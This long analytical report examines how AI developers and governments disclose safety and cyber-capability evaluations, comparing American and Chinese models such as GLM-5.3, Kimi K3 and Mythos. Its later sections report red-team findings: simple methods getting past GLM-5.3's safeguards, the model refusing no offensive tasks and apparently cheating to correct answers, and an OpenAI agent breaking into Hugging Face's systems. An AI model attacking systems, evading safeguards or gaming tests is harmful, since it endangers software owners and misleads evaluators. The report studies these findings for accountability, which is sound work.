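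Developers' own evaluations averaged 0.72 and outsiders' averaged 2.62. Part of that gap comes from how the researchers built the sample. They searched for outside work by topic, so they included a paper only if it evaluated a topic such as bias or privacy. They included developers' reports regardless of content and scored them 0 on each missing topic. The averages are good evidence that developers leave a lot out, but they don't show that an outsider would cover all seven topics better.

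Outsiders also can't supply all the information that developers leave out. Only 12 percent of developers' reports covered data and moderation labour, and nobody outside a company knows whom it hired or on what terms. Where outsiders can test, they have concentrated on American models, followed by Chinese ones. Reuel and colleagues attribute this mainly to the models' popularity.

Environmental reporting declined most. Its average score, calculated by weighting the study's quarterly averages by the number of models, fell from 1.59 for models released in 2022 to 0.23 for those released in the first nine months of 2025. Bias reporting fell less, from 0.87 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, and its average in the last quarter of the data was well above those of the two quarters before. New companies entering the sample could explain some of the change, but some individual companies' scores fell too. Meta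 scored 3 on bias for Llama 2 in July 2023 and 1 for Llama 3 in April 2024. Google scored 3 on environmental costs for a model from December 2021 and 0 for Gemini 2.5. Meta, however, still scored 3 on environmental costs for Llama 4.

The timing is evidence against national rivalry as the cause. Environmental reporting dropped after the third quarter of 2023, and Meta's bias reporting had weakened by April 2024, nine months before DeepSeek released R1. Embarrassment is a simpler explanation for developers' silence about energy use, and some developers gave it when researchers interviewed them. Commercial secrecy is another, because anyone who knows a training run's energy use can estimate how much computing it needed.

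### Capability results come out more often than risk results

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Two researchers scored each answer separately, agreeing in 89.4 percent of cases, and the companies could then contest the results. Twelve companies published capability evaluations of their main model at release, but only four published risk evaluations at release: Israel's AI21 Labs and the American companies Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Only IBM published enough for outsiders to repeat its risk tests.

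Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that capability scores help a company sell its model, while a published risk could help someone who later sues the company over harm. A company could have both motives even without a foreign rival.

Haste may also have contributed. The question was whether a company published its risk results at the time of release. Google's main model in May 2025 was Gemini 2.5, and a Google report with chemical and biological test results for Gemini 2.5 Pro is dated 27 June. Google may therefore have failed to earn the point because it published late, rather than because it hadn't tested.

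Companies from the same country differ widely in how much they disclose, which suggests that national rivalry isn't the main influence on disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave IBM 95 out of 100, but gave xAI and Midjourney, also American, 14 each. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba scored 32 and 26. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company cares about it, and less on incentives across the industry.

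The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, rarely come up in arguments about the race with China. The companies that do, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba, are nearly all in the middle group, which averaged 36. Prestige might make prominent developers more guarded. But the top three also sell mainly to businesses, which have their own reasons to ask suppliers for documents, so the scores can't separate the effect of prestige from that of customer demand.

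The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but this is poor evidence of growing secrecy. The researchers kept only nine of the 100 questions unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and deliberately made several stricter. Only seven companies prepared their own disclosure reports, down from 14 a year earlier, and companies that do so score considerably higher. A few disclosures did stop. For example, AI21 Labs published the amount of computing and energy used to train its 2024 model but not its 2025 model.

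DeepSeek, a Chinese company directly affected by American chip controls, disclosed more about its computing than its leading American competitors did. For its R1 model, it disclosed four of nine items about computing, including the hardware and the length of the final training run. Google disclosed one, and Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed none. This is the opposite of what happened with Chinese supercomputers. DeepSeek probably saw the disclosure as good publicity, since it also had one of the higher scores for reporting financial costs in the study by Reuel and colleagues. A company can use the same figures to advertise cheap training to customers and to its government.

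### Details missing from weapons tests

A model card may report a dangerous-capability evaluation and still leave readers unable to interpret it. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a checklist McCaslin helped write for reporting chemical and biological tests. For most tests, two researchers separately judged whether the report met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three then resolved any disagreements and sent their judgments to the companies for comment.

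Across the reports, 16 of the 23 criteria were met at least partly for at least one test, and eight of those were met fully. No report met the other seven. The documentation for individual tests was much less complete. OpenAI's best-documented test met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, Anthropic's met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. The study selected companies with unusually detailed reports, so reports across the industry probably meet fewer criteria.

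The omissions can change what a result appears to mean. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59 percent on a test of troubleshooting virology lab work, the same as the older o1, using an easier version in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later required models to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 only 35. OpenAI's version missed this progress in a potentially dangerous skill. SecureBio published its recommended method after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI had not ignored it.

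Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it was somewhat better than they were. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, which showed that the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on three others. On one of these tests, the experts had taken a harder version, so the comparison favors the model. Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but published no sample question, so readers couldn't tell whether the set tested recall of facts or the ability to plan.

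Haste or the lack of a shared reporting practice is a more likely explanation for most of these omissions than security against foreign readers. Three American companies worried about the same adversary would presumably withhold the same details, but one company often published what another left out. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores for the virology test and Google DeepMind did not, while only Google DeepMind gave labelled margins of error.

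The criteria that no report satisfied need separate explanations. None fully described how testers got the best performance out of the model, and those techniques would help competitors anywhere. None printed a sample question, perhaps because developers feared helping an attacker or spoiling the test. None stated in advance what result would disprove its conclusion. Doing so takes almost no effort and reveals no secrets, but it would make it harder for a company to release a model after a bad result.

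### How developers in different countries compare

The broadest recent comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts, including the head of an AI safety institute in Beijing, then gave grades in the areas they knew. The overall score is an average on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

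The table shows the institute's overall scores and its grades for risk assessment, along with two measures from 2025. The first is how many of five risk items Wan and colleagues found disclosed, and the second is the average for social-impact reporting from Reuel and colleagues. A dash means that the study gave no comparable figure.

| Developer | Country | Overall safety score, 2026 | Risk assessment, 2026 | Risk items disclosed, 2025 | Social-impact score (0 to 3), 2025 |
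|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | 3 | 0.51 |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C+ | 3 | 0.74 |
| Google | United States | 2.01 | C+ | 1 | 1.17 |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | 1 | 1.18 |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | – | 0.29 |
| Alibaba | China | 0.87 | F | 0 | – |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | D- | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | 1 | 0.77 |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | 0 | 0.32 |

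The five American companies have an average overall score of 1.78 and the three Chinese companies 0.74, but the rankings vary considerably by measure. DeepSeek ranks second from last in the safety index, yet it disclosed as many of the five risk items as Google and Meta and reported more on social impacts than Anthropic or OpenAI.

Model cards differ most between countries in their dangerous-capability evaluations. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 described tests in which nine biologists and two chemists probed whether the model could help with biological and chemical weapons. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the company's early-warning level for cyber attacks, but not the higher level that its policy treats as critical. Meta judged that Muse Spark would be high-risk in chemistry and biology without safeguards, and moderate-risk or lower with them. Such findings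 offer little obvious help in winning customers, but American developers published them despite competition with China.

American companies' safety testing and reporting also have large gaps. xAI tested Grok 4.1 for biological and cyber abilities but did not assign it a risk level. The reviewers noted that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers finished only after OpenAI's own staff had been using the model widely for some time, which suggests that the company did not wait for safety results before using the model internally.

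Mistral, in France, is a useful comparison because it is outside the contest between the United States and China. The institute's staff found no mention of biological, chemical or cyber risk tests for Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max. A developer can therefore publish nothing on these risks even when neither country's rank is at stake. Mistral does appeal to European sovereignty to sell defence products, but its leaders also play down extreme risks, which is reason enough not to spend money on measuring them.

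These grades measure published evidence more than actual conduct. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice because companies control what they disclose. Companies also earn credit on a few indicators for cooperating with the institute or agreeing with its outlook, for example by answering its questionnaire or endorsing a statement in favour of prohibiting superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

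### What Chinese developers publish and what they file

Chinese developers publish on safety, mostly on subjects other than weapons. In the institute's index, reviewers credited Alibaba with disclosing its model's tendency to misbehave and with scoring better than they expected on safety benchmarks. They considered Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers. Z.ai also answered the institute's questionnaire, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. For harms from current models, Alibaba and Z.ai both got a C-, above Meta's D- and xAI's F. Wan and colleagues report that DeepSeek has published a list of the safety measures it applied to R1 after the main training.

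Neither index scored Moonshot, whose launch table for Kimi K3 included no safety test.

GLM-5 scored 43.2 percent on CyberGym, which tests whether AI can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. Z.ai's technical report listed the score as a capability result, and the institute's staff did not count it as risk assessment. Anthropic used the same benchmark to judge whether Opus 4.7 was dangerous. A count of safety evaluations therefore depends partly on whether developers label such scores as capability or risk results.

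Chinese law makes regulators an audience for companies' safety results. According to the institute's summary of the rules, companies are legally required to file their algorithms with the authorities, assess security before launch, label AI-generated content and record where training data came from. Models must also refuse certain requests. The national standard for the security assessment, GB/T 45654-2025, is formally voluntary, but regulators use it to judge compliance with the binding rules. Penalties can reach 50 million yuan or 5 percent of turnover.

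A Chinese developer may therefore have filed test results with a regulator without putting them in a model card. American companies have relied more on voluntary promises and public documents, and state laws such as California's now require the largest companies to publish summaries of their risk assessments. A study based only on model cards will tend to rate the American system higher, regardless of what testing takes place in each country.

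But Chinese filings probably don't cover the whole difference. According to the Future of Life Institute, no binding national rule or standard in China explicitly covers the most extreme risks of advanced models. A draft standard from Shanghai lists malicious software, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication as potentially dangerous abilities, but its testing clause focuses on cyber attacks. A national policy document recommends regular tests for loss of control but doesn't require them. It is unknown whether DeepSeek tested V4 for knowledge of weapons. The company had no clear legal duty to do so, and the lack of a reported test isn't evidence that it didn't run one.

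Regulation also seems to influence what Chinese companies report. Z.ai averaged only 0.29 for social-impact reporting but scored 1.43 on sensitive content, slightly more than Anthropic or OpenAI. Sensitive content is the topic closest to the Chinese requirement that models refuse certain requests.

National rivalry could be another reason developers don't report results on weapons. A Chinese developer might fear that evidence of a dangerous ability would lead to new American restrictions. Chinese supercomputing centres apparently had the same fear when they stopped submitting their fastest machines. But Z.ai published its CyberGym score, which is evidence against this explanation, at least for cyber abilities. The reason may instead be cost, since tests with biologists take money and time, and a company can skip them if it has no legal duty or public promise to run them.

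Many Chinese models are also open-weight, and cards for such models often give little information. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* finds that whether a card mentions safety is more closely associated with the model's developer than with its popularity or technical features. This suggests company habit, although differences between developers could still reflect differences between their countries. Many safety sections contain only a general warning that the model may generate harmful content, with no description of testing.

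### What happens if a rival is less careful

American developers have also made parts of their safety policies depend on what competitors do. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute described three changes in 2026. Anthropic had replaced a promise to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous with a promise to consider pausing in light of competitors' conduct. OpenAI's policy, in one reviewer's words, "leaves room for adjustments on requirements contingent upon competitor behaviors". Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its policy.

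The three changes differ. Anthropic's change is about whether to stop development, and OpenAI's is about how strict its requirements must be while work continues. The reviewers describe Google DeepMind's as the loss of a commitment. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) interpreted the retreat as a sign that the companies' voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

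In describing these policies, the reviewers refer to competitors, not countries. On that reading, a careless release by xAI could matter to OpenAI as much as one by DeepSeek. A company that keeps expensive safeguards while a competitor drops them may lose customers wherever the competitor is based, so commercial pressure can explain the conditions. A written exception also makes it harder to accuse a company of breaking its own policy.

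In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed, within days of each other, the option of slowing or pausing the most advanced AI development. According to the institute, their condition was that well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time under identical and verifiable terms. National rivalry is therefore part of their stated reason for not acting alone. The companies may sincerely believe that a one-sided pause would achieve little, but the condition also means they would not have to slow down unless China agrees.

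A condition about competitors could still have a national effect in practice. Chinese companies release many of the strongest open-weight models, which developers can't withdraw once people have downloaded them. A company that wanted to cite a less careful rival could point to Kimi K3, whose safeguards failed in the British and American cyber tests, but K3 was also much weaker at cyber attacks than the leading American models. A rival's high place on a general leaderboard would therefore be a poor reason to relax cyber safeguards, and only a test of its cyber ability could justify doing so.

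One reasonable argument for such conditions is that strict safeguards on a model prevent less harm if anyone can already download another model that gives the same dangerous help. The reviewers object that every company can then wait for another to lower its standards first. One of them argued that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety policies across the industry. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team takes fewer precautions when it is close to its rival, and these policies officially permit that response.

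### The evidence that Anthropic redacted

In November 2026, Anthropic openly redacted most of the evidence that METR, an independent evaluator, found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could accelerate other developers.

Evidence of this kind can help the public judge how soon more dangerous models may arrive, but it can also show competitors which methods work. Ding's model of safety warnings predicts that a laboratory with a large lead will publish less for this reason. Anthropic had already given METR the evidence, so cost and haste don't explain the redactions.

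Anthropic's stated reason for the redaction applies to OpenAI and Google as much as to DeepSeek, so ordinary commercial secrecy is enough to explain it. A national motive is possible, because the other developers include Chinese companies, but a redaction in a public report hides the material from American and Chinese competitors alike. Sharing it with American competitors but not Chinese ones would be stronger evidence of a national motive. The secrecy also need not be selfish, since a company that believes a faster race is more dangerous has a safety reason to keep its methods private, even though doing so also protects its lead.

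Companies also cite security as a reason for secrecy in other areas, and this deserves some scepticism. Anthropic and Google gave Wan and colleagues that reason for not disclosing several items. Yet both described how they protect their models from theft, which many people would expect them to keep secret for security reasons. Companies can often share useful information about a sensitive matter without revealing what an attacker or competitor needs.

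The redactions left the public better informed than complete silence would have, because METR told readers that the evidence existed, that it had seen it and that it considered it important. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they can't examine. STREAM's rules for weapons tests similarly let a company withhold sensitive details and still satisfy a criterion if it gives its reason and an outside party vouches for what is missing.

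## When a dangerous ability becomes a national achievement

Chinese developers publish little about weapons tests, but they publish scores from tests of how well their models can attack software. Someone who finds a flaw in a program can repair it or exploit it, so a high score helps promote a model as useful and also shows that it is dangerous. In the summer of 2026, politicians and journalists also treated these scores as a sign of whether China or the United States was ahead.

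### The scores behind the headlines

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that it made by further training GLM-5.2's base model. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that day that the company said GLM-5.3 had come close to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in identifying software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 is a version of Claude Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic supplies it only to organisations it has vetted. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, includes three cyber benchmarks.

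| Benchmark | What it measures | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's model | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding known flaws in real software (percent) | 84.5 | 83.8 | 83.6 | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| ExploitBench | Progress towards working attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine (percent) | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 | 32.2 | 24.4 |
| ExploitGym | Attack-development tasks completed in six hours, out of 869 | 130 | 247 | 293 | 70 | 39 |

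GLM-5.3 leads on CyberGym by 0.7 points, or about 11 of the benchmark's 1,507 tasks. Z.ai ran the test once, and a score near 84 percent on that many independent tasks has a standard error of about 0.9 points, which is larger than the lead. EvoLink, a software vendor, also noticed that Z.ai's Chinese documentation lists the score as 83.5, which would put GLM-5.3 behind. The discrepancy seems more likely to come from a mistake or an earlier run than from a deliberate choice, because a company trying to impress readers at home would hardly give them the lower number.

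The leading models differ much more on the two tests of building attacks, where GLM-5.3 was far behind. Z.ai published those results too, but some headlines relied on the narrow win. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), which uses Z.ai's name in China, described the model as edging past Western rivals. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) mentioned the weaker results but still concluded that China might be closing the gap.

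The sources disagree about which Anthropic model GLM-5.3 beat. Baptista and Chen name Mythos 5, but the model card lists the same scores under Fable 5 "w/ fallback", with no explanation of the fallback. Anthropic had restricted Mythos for fear of misuse, so beating it is a more impressive and more alarming claim than beating Fable.

Z.ai presented the launch mainly as a contest between open and closed models. It argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools, and wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield", according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Axios also reported that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model on cyber tasks. In the model card, Z.ai calls the cyber ability "emergent", which suggests a by-product, and says that it developed faster than expected. Both accounts can be true if the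 training worked better than planned.

### A safety delay without safety results

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks, saying it needed to finish security assessments and strengthen the safeguards. In a statement that TraeAI quotes, the company acknowledged "clear dual-use risks", meaning the same abilities can help or harm. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing AI safety consultancy Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

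Z.ai said it would screen risky requests, monitor the model's work, train the model to reject malicious tasks, and limit the most sensitive functions to verified users. It then published the weights on 25 August, three days before its own deadline, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. The footnotes explaining the benchmark methods came with the weights, eleven days after the scores.

None of the 16 rows of results in the model card measures how often GLM-5.3 refuses harmful requests or how easily someone can bypass its safeguards. Z.ai may have run such tests during the delay, but the card doesn't report them.

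Outsiders soon tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple methods got past them between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. These researchers work for Anthropic, which gains if customers think a cheaper competitor is reckless. But *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 also refused none of the offensive tasks set by Irregular, a security research firm. GLM-5.2 had behaved the same way in tests by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

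Even strong safeguards would have had limited value once the weights were public. Z.ai admitted that it could not control how people modified the model after that. The delay could still help if software makers used it to fix flaws. Z.ai and its partners, including several Chinese security companies, said they had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects.

### Opposite readings of Kimi K3

Three weeks before the GLM-5.3 launch, UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Besides ExploitBench, they used a simulated company network in which a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, which the testers took to mean it could attack small, weakly defended systems if someone gave it initial access.

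The testers called their report preliminary and said they had used a small set of benchmarks. K3's overall cyber rating came from ExploitBench alone, so it had a wider margin of error than other models' ratings. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off an alarm had no consequences.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department runs CAISI, was less cautious. He posted that the report showed K3 "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models" and that the United States "continues to lead in frontier AI", crediting American innovators. The first statement is accurate for cyber ability. The second may well have been true, but cyber tests alone can't establish a lead in AI generally. The quoted passage doesn't mention the finding that K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks.

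He was also claiming credit for something a security official might regret, because the American lead on ExploitBench is a greater ability to attack software. If someone stole one of the leading models or defeated its safeguards, that lead would measure how much more harm the model could do than K3.

Other American politicians used K3 differently. Days earlier, David Sacks had used its coding rank to argue against regulation. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cited the safeguards finding in a letter to the Commerce Department that also complained about unpublished test results on Chinese models. Each of the three chose a real result that suited his argument.

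Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) criticised the dispute between Washington and Beijing over whose models people should use. The most important news that week, it said, was that an OpenAI agent had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, then helped Hugging Face investigate the attack after the guardrails on leading American models led them to decline, according to Axios.

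### What later tests of GLM-5.3 found

Three organisations have tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, and their results show how much a score for a dangerous ability depends on the tester's effort. The figures for CAISI and Japan's AI Safety Institute come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

| Tester | How it scored each task | GLM-5.3's score |
|---|---|---|
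| Z.ai | Combined results across three revisions | 54.4 percent |
| CAISI | Best of three attempts | About 61 percent |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, first run | One attempt | 3.8 percent |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, second run | One attempt, with new settings | 52.1 percent |

In the Japanese institute's first run, GLM-5.3 scored below GLM-5.2. The institute found in the records that the model had submitted no work for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. It changed three settings that govern how the test software handles the model's reasoning, and the score rose nearly fourteenfold. The institute could not tell which setting had mattered most.

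A developer that wanted its model to look harmless could have stopped after the first run and honestly reported 3.8 percent, even though the test was poor. But if a developer wants credit for cyber ability, it has good reason to find the fault in the test. Commercial or national prestige can therefore make a dangerous-capability evaluation more accurate, because developers gain it by getting their model's best performance. They don't gain the same prestige from testing safeguards thoroughly.

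The second Japanese result also supports Z.ai's own figure. GLM-5.3 gained full control of the target in seven of the 41 tasks, whereas K3 never did in the British and American tests. The institute warned that it had tested the JavaScript engine without the other protections of a real browser, and that the model might have seen public information about these flaws during training.

Irregular found signs of such familiarity in a separate test, in which GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. Code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. CyberGym uses known flaws in real software, so memory may have contributed to the 84.5 percent score as well. But Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models. If all the models benefit about equally, memory inflates their scores more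 than it changes their ranking.

The gap was wider on harder tasks. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a separate, slightly different assessment, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

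Anthropic's test showed a smaller gap between Mythos and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 than Z.ai's results did. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 percent of attempts and Mythos in 14 percent, so GLM-5.3 succeeded about 86 percent as often. In the ExploitBench results Z.ai reported, GLM-5.3 scored only 70 percent as high as Mythos. The tests differ, and Anthropic may have used the earlier Mythos Preview. Still, a company eager to show an American lead would have had little reason to publicise a two-point gap. Anthropic argues in its article that dangerous abilities are spreading to models without adequate safeguards, and a small gap strengthens that argument.

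### Months behind, or months to prepare

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber ability can also be read as either a warning or a national achievement. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the best closed models. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

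The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. CAISI also judged the two models similar in cyber ability. In simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also thinks its tests slightly underestimate open-weight models, since it made no special effort to improve their performance.

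Other estimates are similar. Barry estimated six to seven months for Epoch AI, and Lyptus Research estimated about 5.7 months using 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AsiaOne reported that CAISI estimated about four months for GLM-5.3. That matches the average lag Epoch AI found for open-weight models' general ability in 2026.

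In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had ever seen. In July, the institute said it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps. If CAISI's estimate is right, GLM-5.3 came close to doing so by its launch in August, four months after the April jumps.

UK AISI treats the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix their systems before anyone can download a model of similar ability. By that measure, a shorter lag hurts every country that depends on the same software, including China. An American company that released an equally capable open-weight model would shorten the preparation time just as much, although that would not count as China catching up.

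### How American developers describe the same ability

Anthropic also presented a dangerous ability as an achievement. Fasano and colleagues, writing after the April launch of Mythos Preview, call it the first AI model able to build sophisticated cyber attacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave the model only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Z.ai's count of 2,436 is the same kind of claim, and Baptista and Chen saw a similarity to Glasswing in its promise of a "consistent and responsible process" for widening access.

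When a developer withholds a model because it is too capable, it also shows competitors what to aim for. Restricting Mythos seems to have made it a more valuable standard for comparison. In June the Chinese security company 360 said its system for finding vulnerabilities had reached the level of Mythos, although that system combines AI models with other tools.

The two companies' policies still differ in substance. Anthropic kept Mythos restricted, while Z.ai's limits on the model itself ended when it published the weights. Anthropic can also withdraw access from a customer who misuses a closed model.

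American executives were more alarmed by the ability when a competitor had it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* recounts that three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Weeks earlier, OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Brockman's concern was reasonable, since nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, but he also had a commercial interest in closed models. Anthropic's article likewise opens by contrasting GLM-5.3 with "other frontier models", which compares products more than countries.

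### Why Z.ai published a dangerous score

Z.ai had published a CyberGym score for GLM-5 as well, but by August it had more reason to withhold such a score. Axios reported in its coverage of the launch that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models as they approached the ability of closed ones. A high cyber score could only strengthen the case for regulation, yet Z.ai put the new model's score near the top of its model card.

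But the company also had security products to sell. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that it introduced OpenVuln, a service that scans code for vulnerabilities, along with the model. It also planned to add code auditing to its programming product. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reported that a co-founder, Tang Jie, described GLM-5.3 as "ready for cyber defense". These products and the planned Shanghai share listing are enough to explain why the company published its cyber scores.

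The delay is harder to explain by commercial motives alone, because it postponed a release that many developers wanted. It may have been a sincere precaution. It may also have been good marketing, since a model that needs a safety delay sounds powerful, or an attempt to forestall regulators in either country. Readers could better judge whether it was a sincere precaution if Z.ai had published the findings of its two-week assessment.

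Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are also unusual cases. They attracted government testers and headlines because they were strong, and a developer that measured a dangerous ability and kept the result private would have attracted neither. Z.ai's next launches will be more informative. If Washington restricts open-weight models because of their cyber ability, and Z.ai then drops the cyber results from its model card while still selling its code-scanning service, commercial motives will no longer be enough to explain what it reports.

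## What governments test, publish and do with rankings

Governments that test AI models decide which results to publish, as Z.ai did when it chose the cyber scores for its model card. They have no model to sell, so commercial interest is a less likely reason for them to withhold results. But they do have to protect secret information and honour agreements with companies.

### CAISI's instructions

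In its *2025 AI Action Plan*, the Trump administration told CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and to publish the results "as appropriate". The plan would also limit federal contracts to developers whose language models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias".

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* web page describes CAISI's wider mandate, which also refers to rivals. CAISI makes voluntary testing agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, such as help with cyber attacks or chemical weapons. It also compares American systems with those of "adversary" countries, tracks the use of foreign models and assesses "the state of international SI competition" (SI stands for super intelligence,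 the president's preferred term for AI). CAISI is also expected to ensure American dominance of international standards, a task the U.S. Department of Commerce had already given it in 2025.

Comparing countries is therefore part of CAISI's job, so the national framing does not come only from politicians who read the scores afterwards. This affects which models CAISI reports on, but it is no reason to think the scores are wrong.

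### Three reports on Chinese models

Besides its work on DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, CAISI has published these assessments:

| Models and date | What CAISI measured | Main American comparison models | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Performance, cost, security, censorship, adoption | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Behind in performance, cost, security and adoption |
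| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Cyber, software, science, mathematics, censorship, adoption | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Best Chinese model, but behind the leading American ones |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Cyber, software, science, mathematics, resistance to hijacking, safeguards | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Probably the best open-weight model, about level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025 |

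Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the first report in a statement that NIST published. He said "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind," and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Readers can check the first claim against the scores, in percent, that CAISI published in December.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
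| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 87.7 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

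DeepSeek V3.1 trailed GPT-5 by 29 and 34 points on the two cyber tests, but by less than a point on MMLU-Pro. Lutnick's summary is fair for cyber and some of the mathematics, but wrong for general knowledge.

The choice of comparison model matters even more. V3.1 beat OpenAI's gpt-oss, the American open-weight model in the comparison, on six of the eight benchmarks, and Kimi K2 Thinking beat it on seven. A hospital or bank that needed to run a model on its own machines could have read these scores as a Chinese lead. CAISI acknowledged that K2 Thinking had advanced the open-weight frontier, but the headline was that it lagged behind the leading American models. Both statements are accurate, but the second better suited an official who wanted to sound confident.

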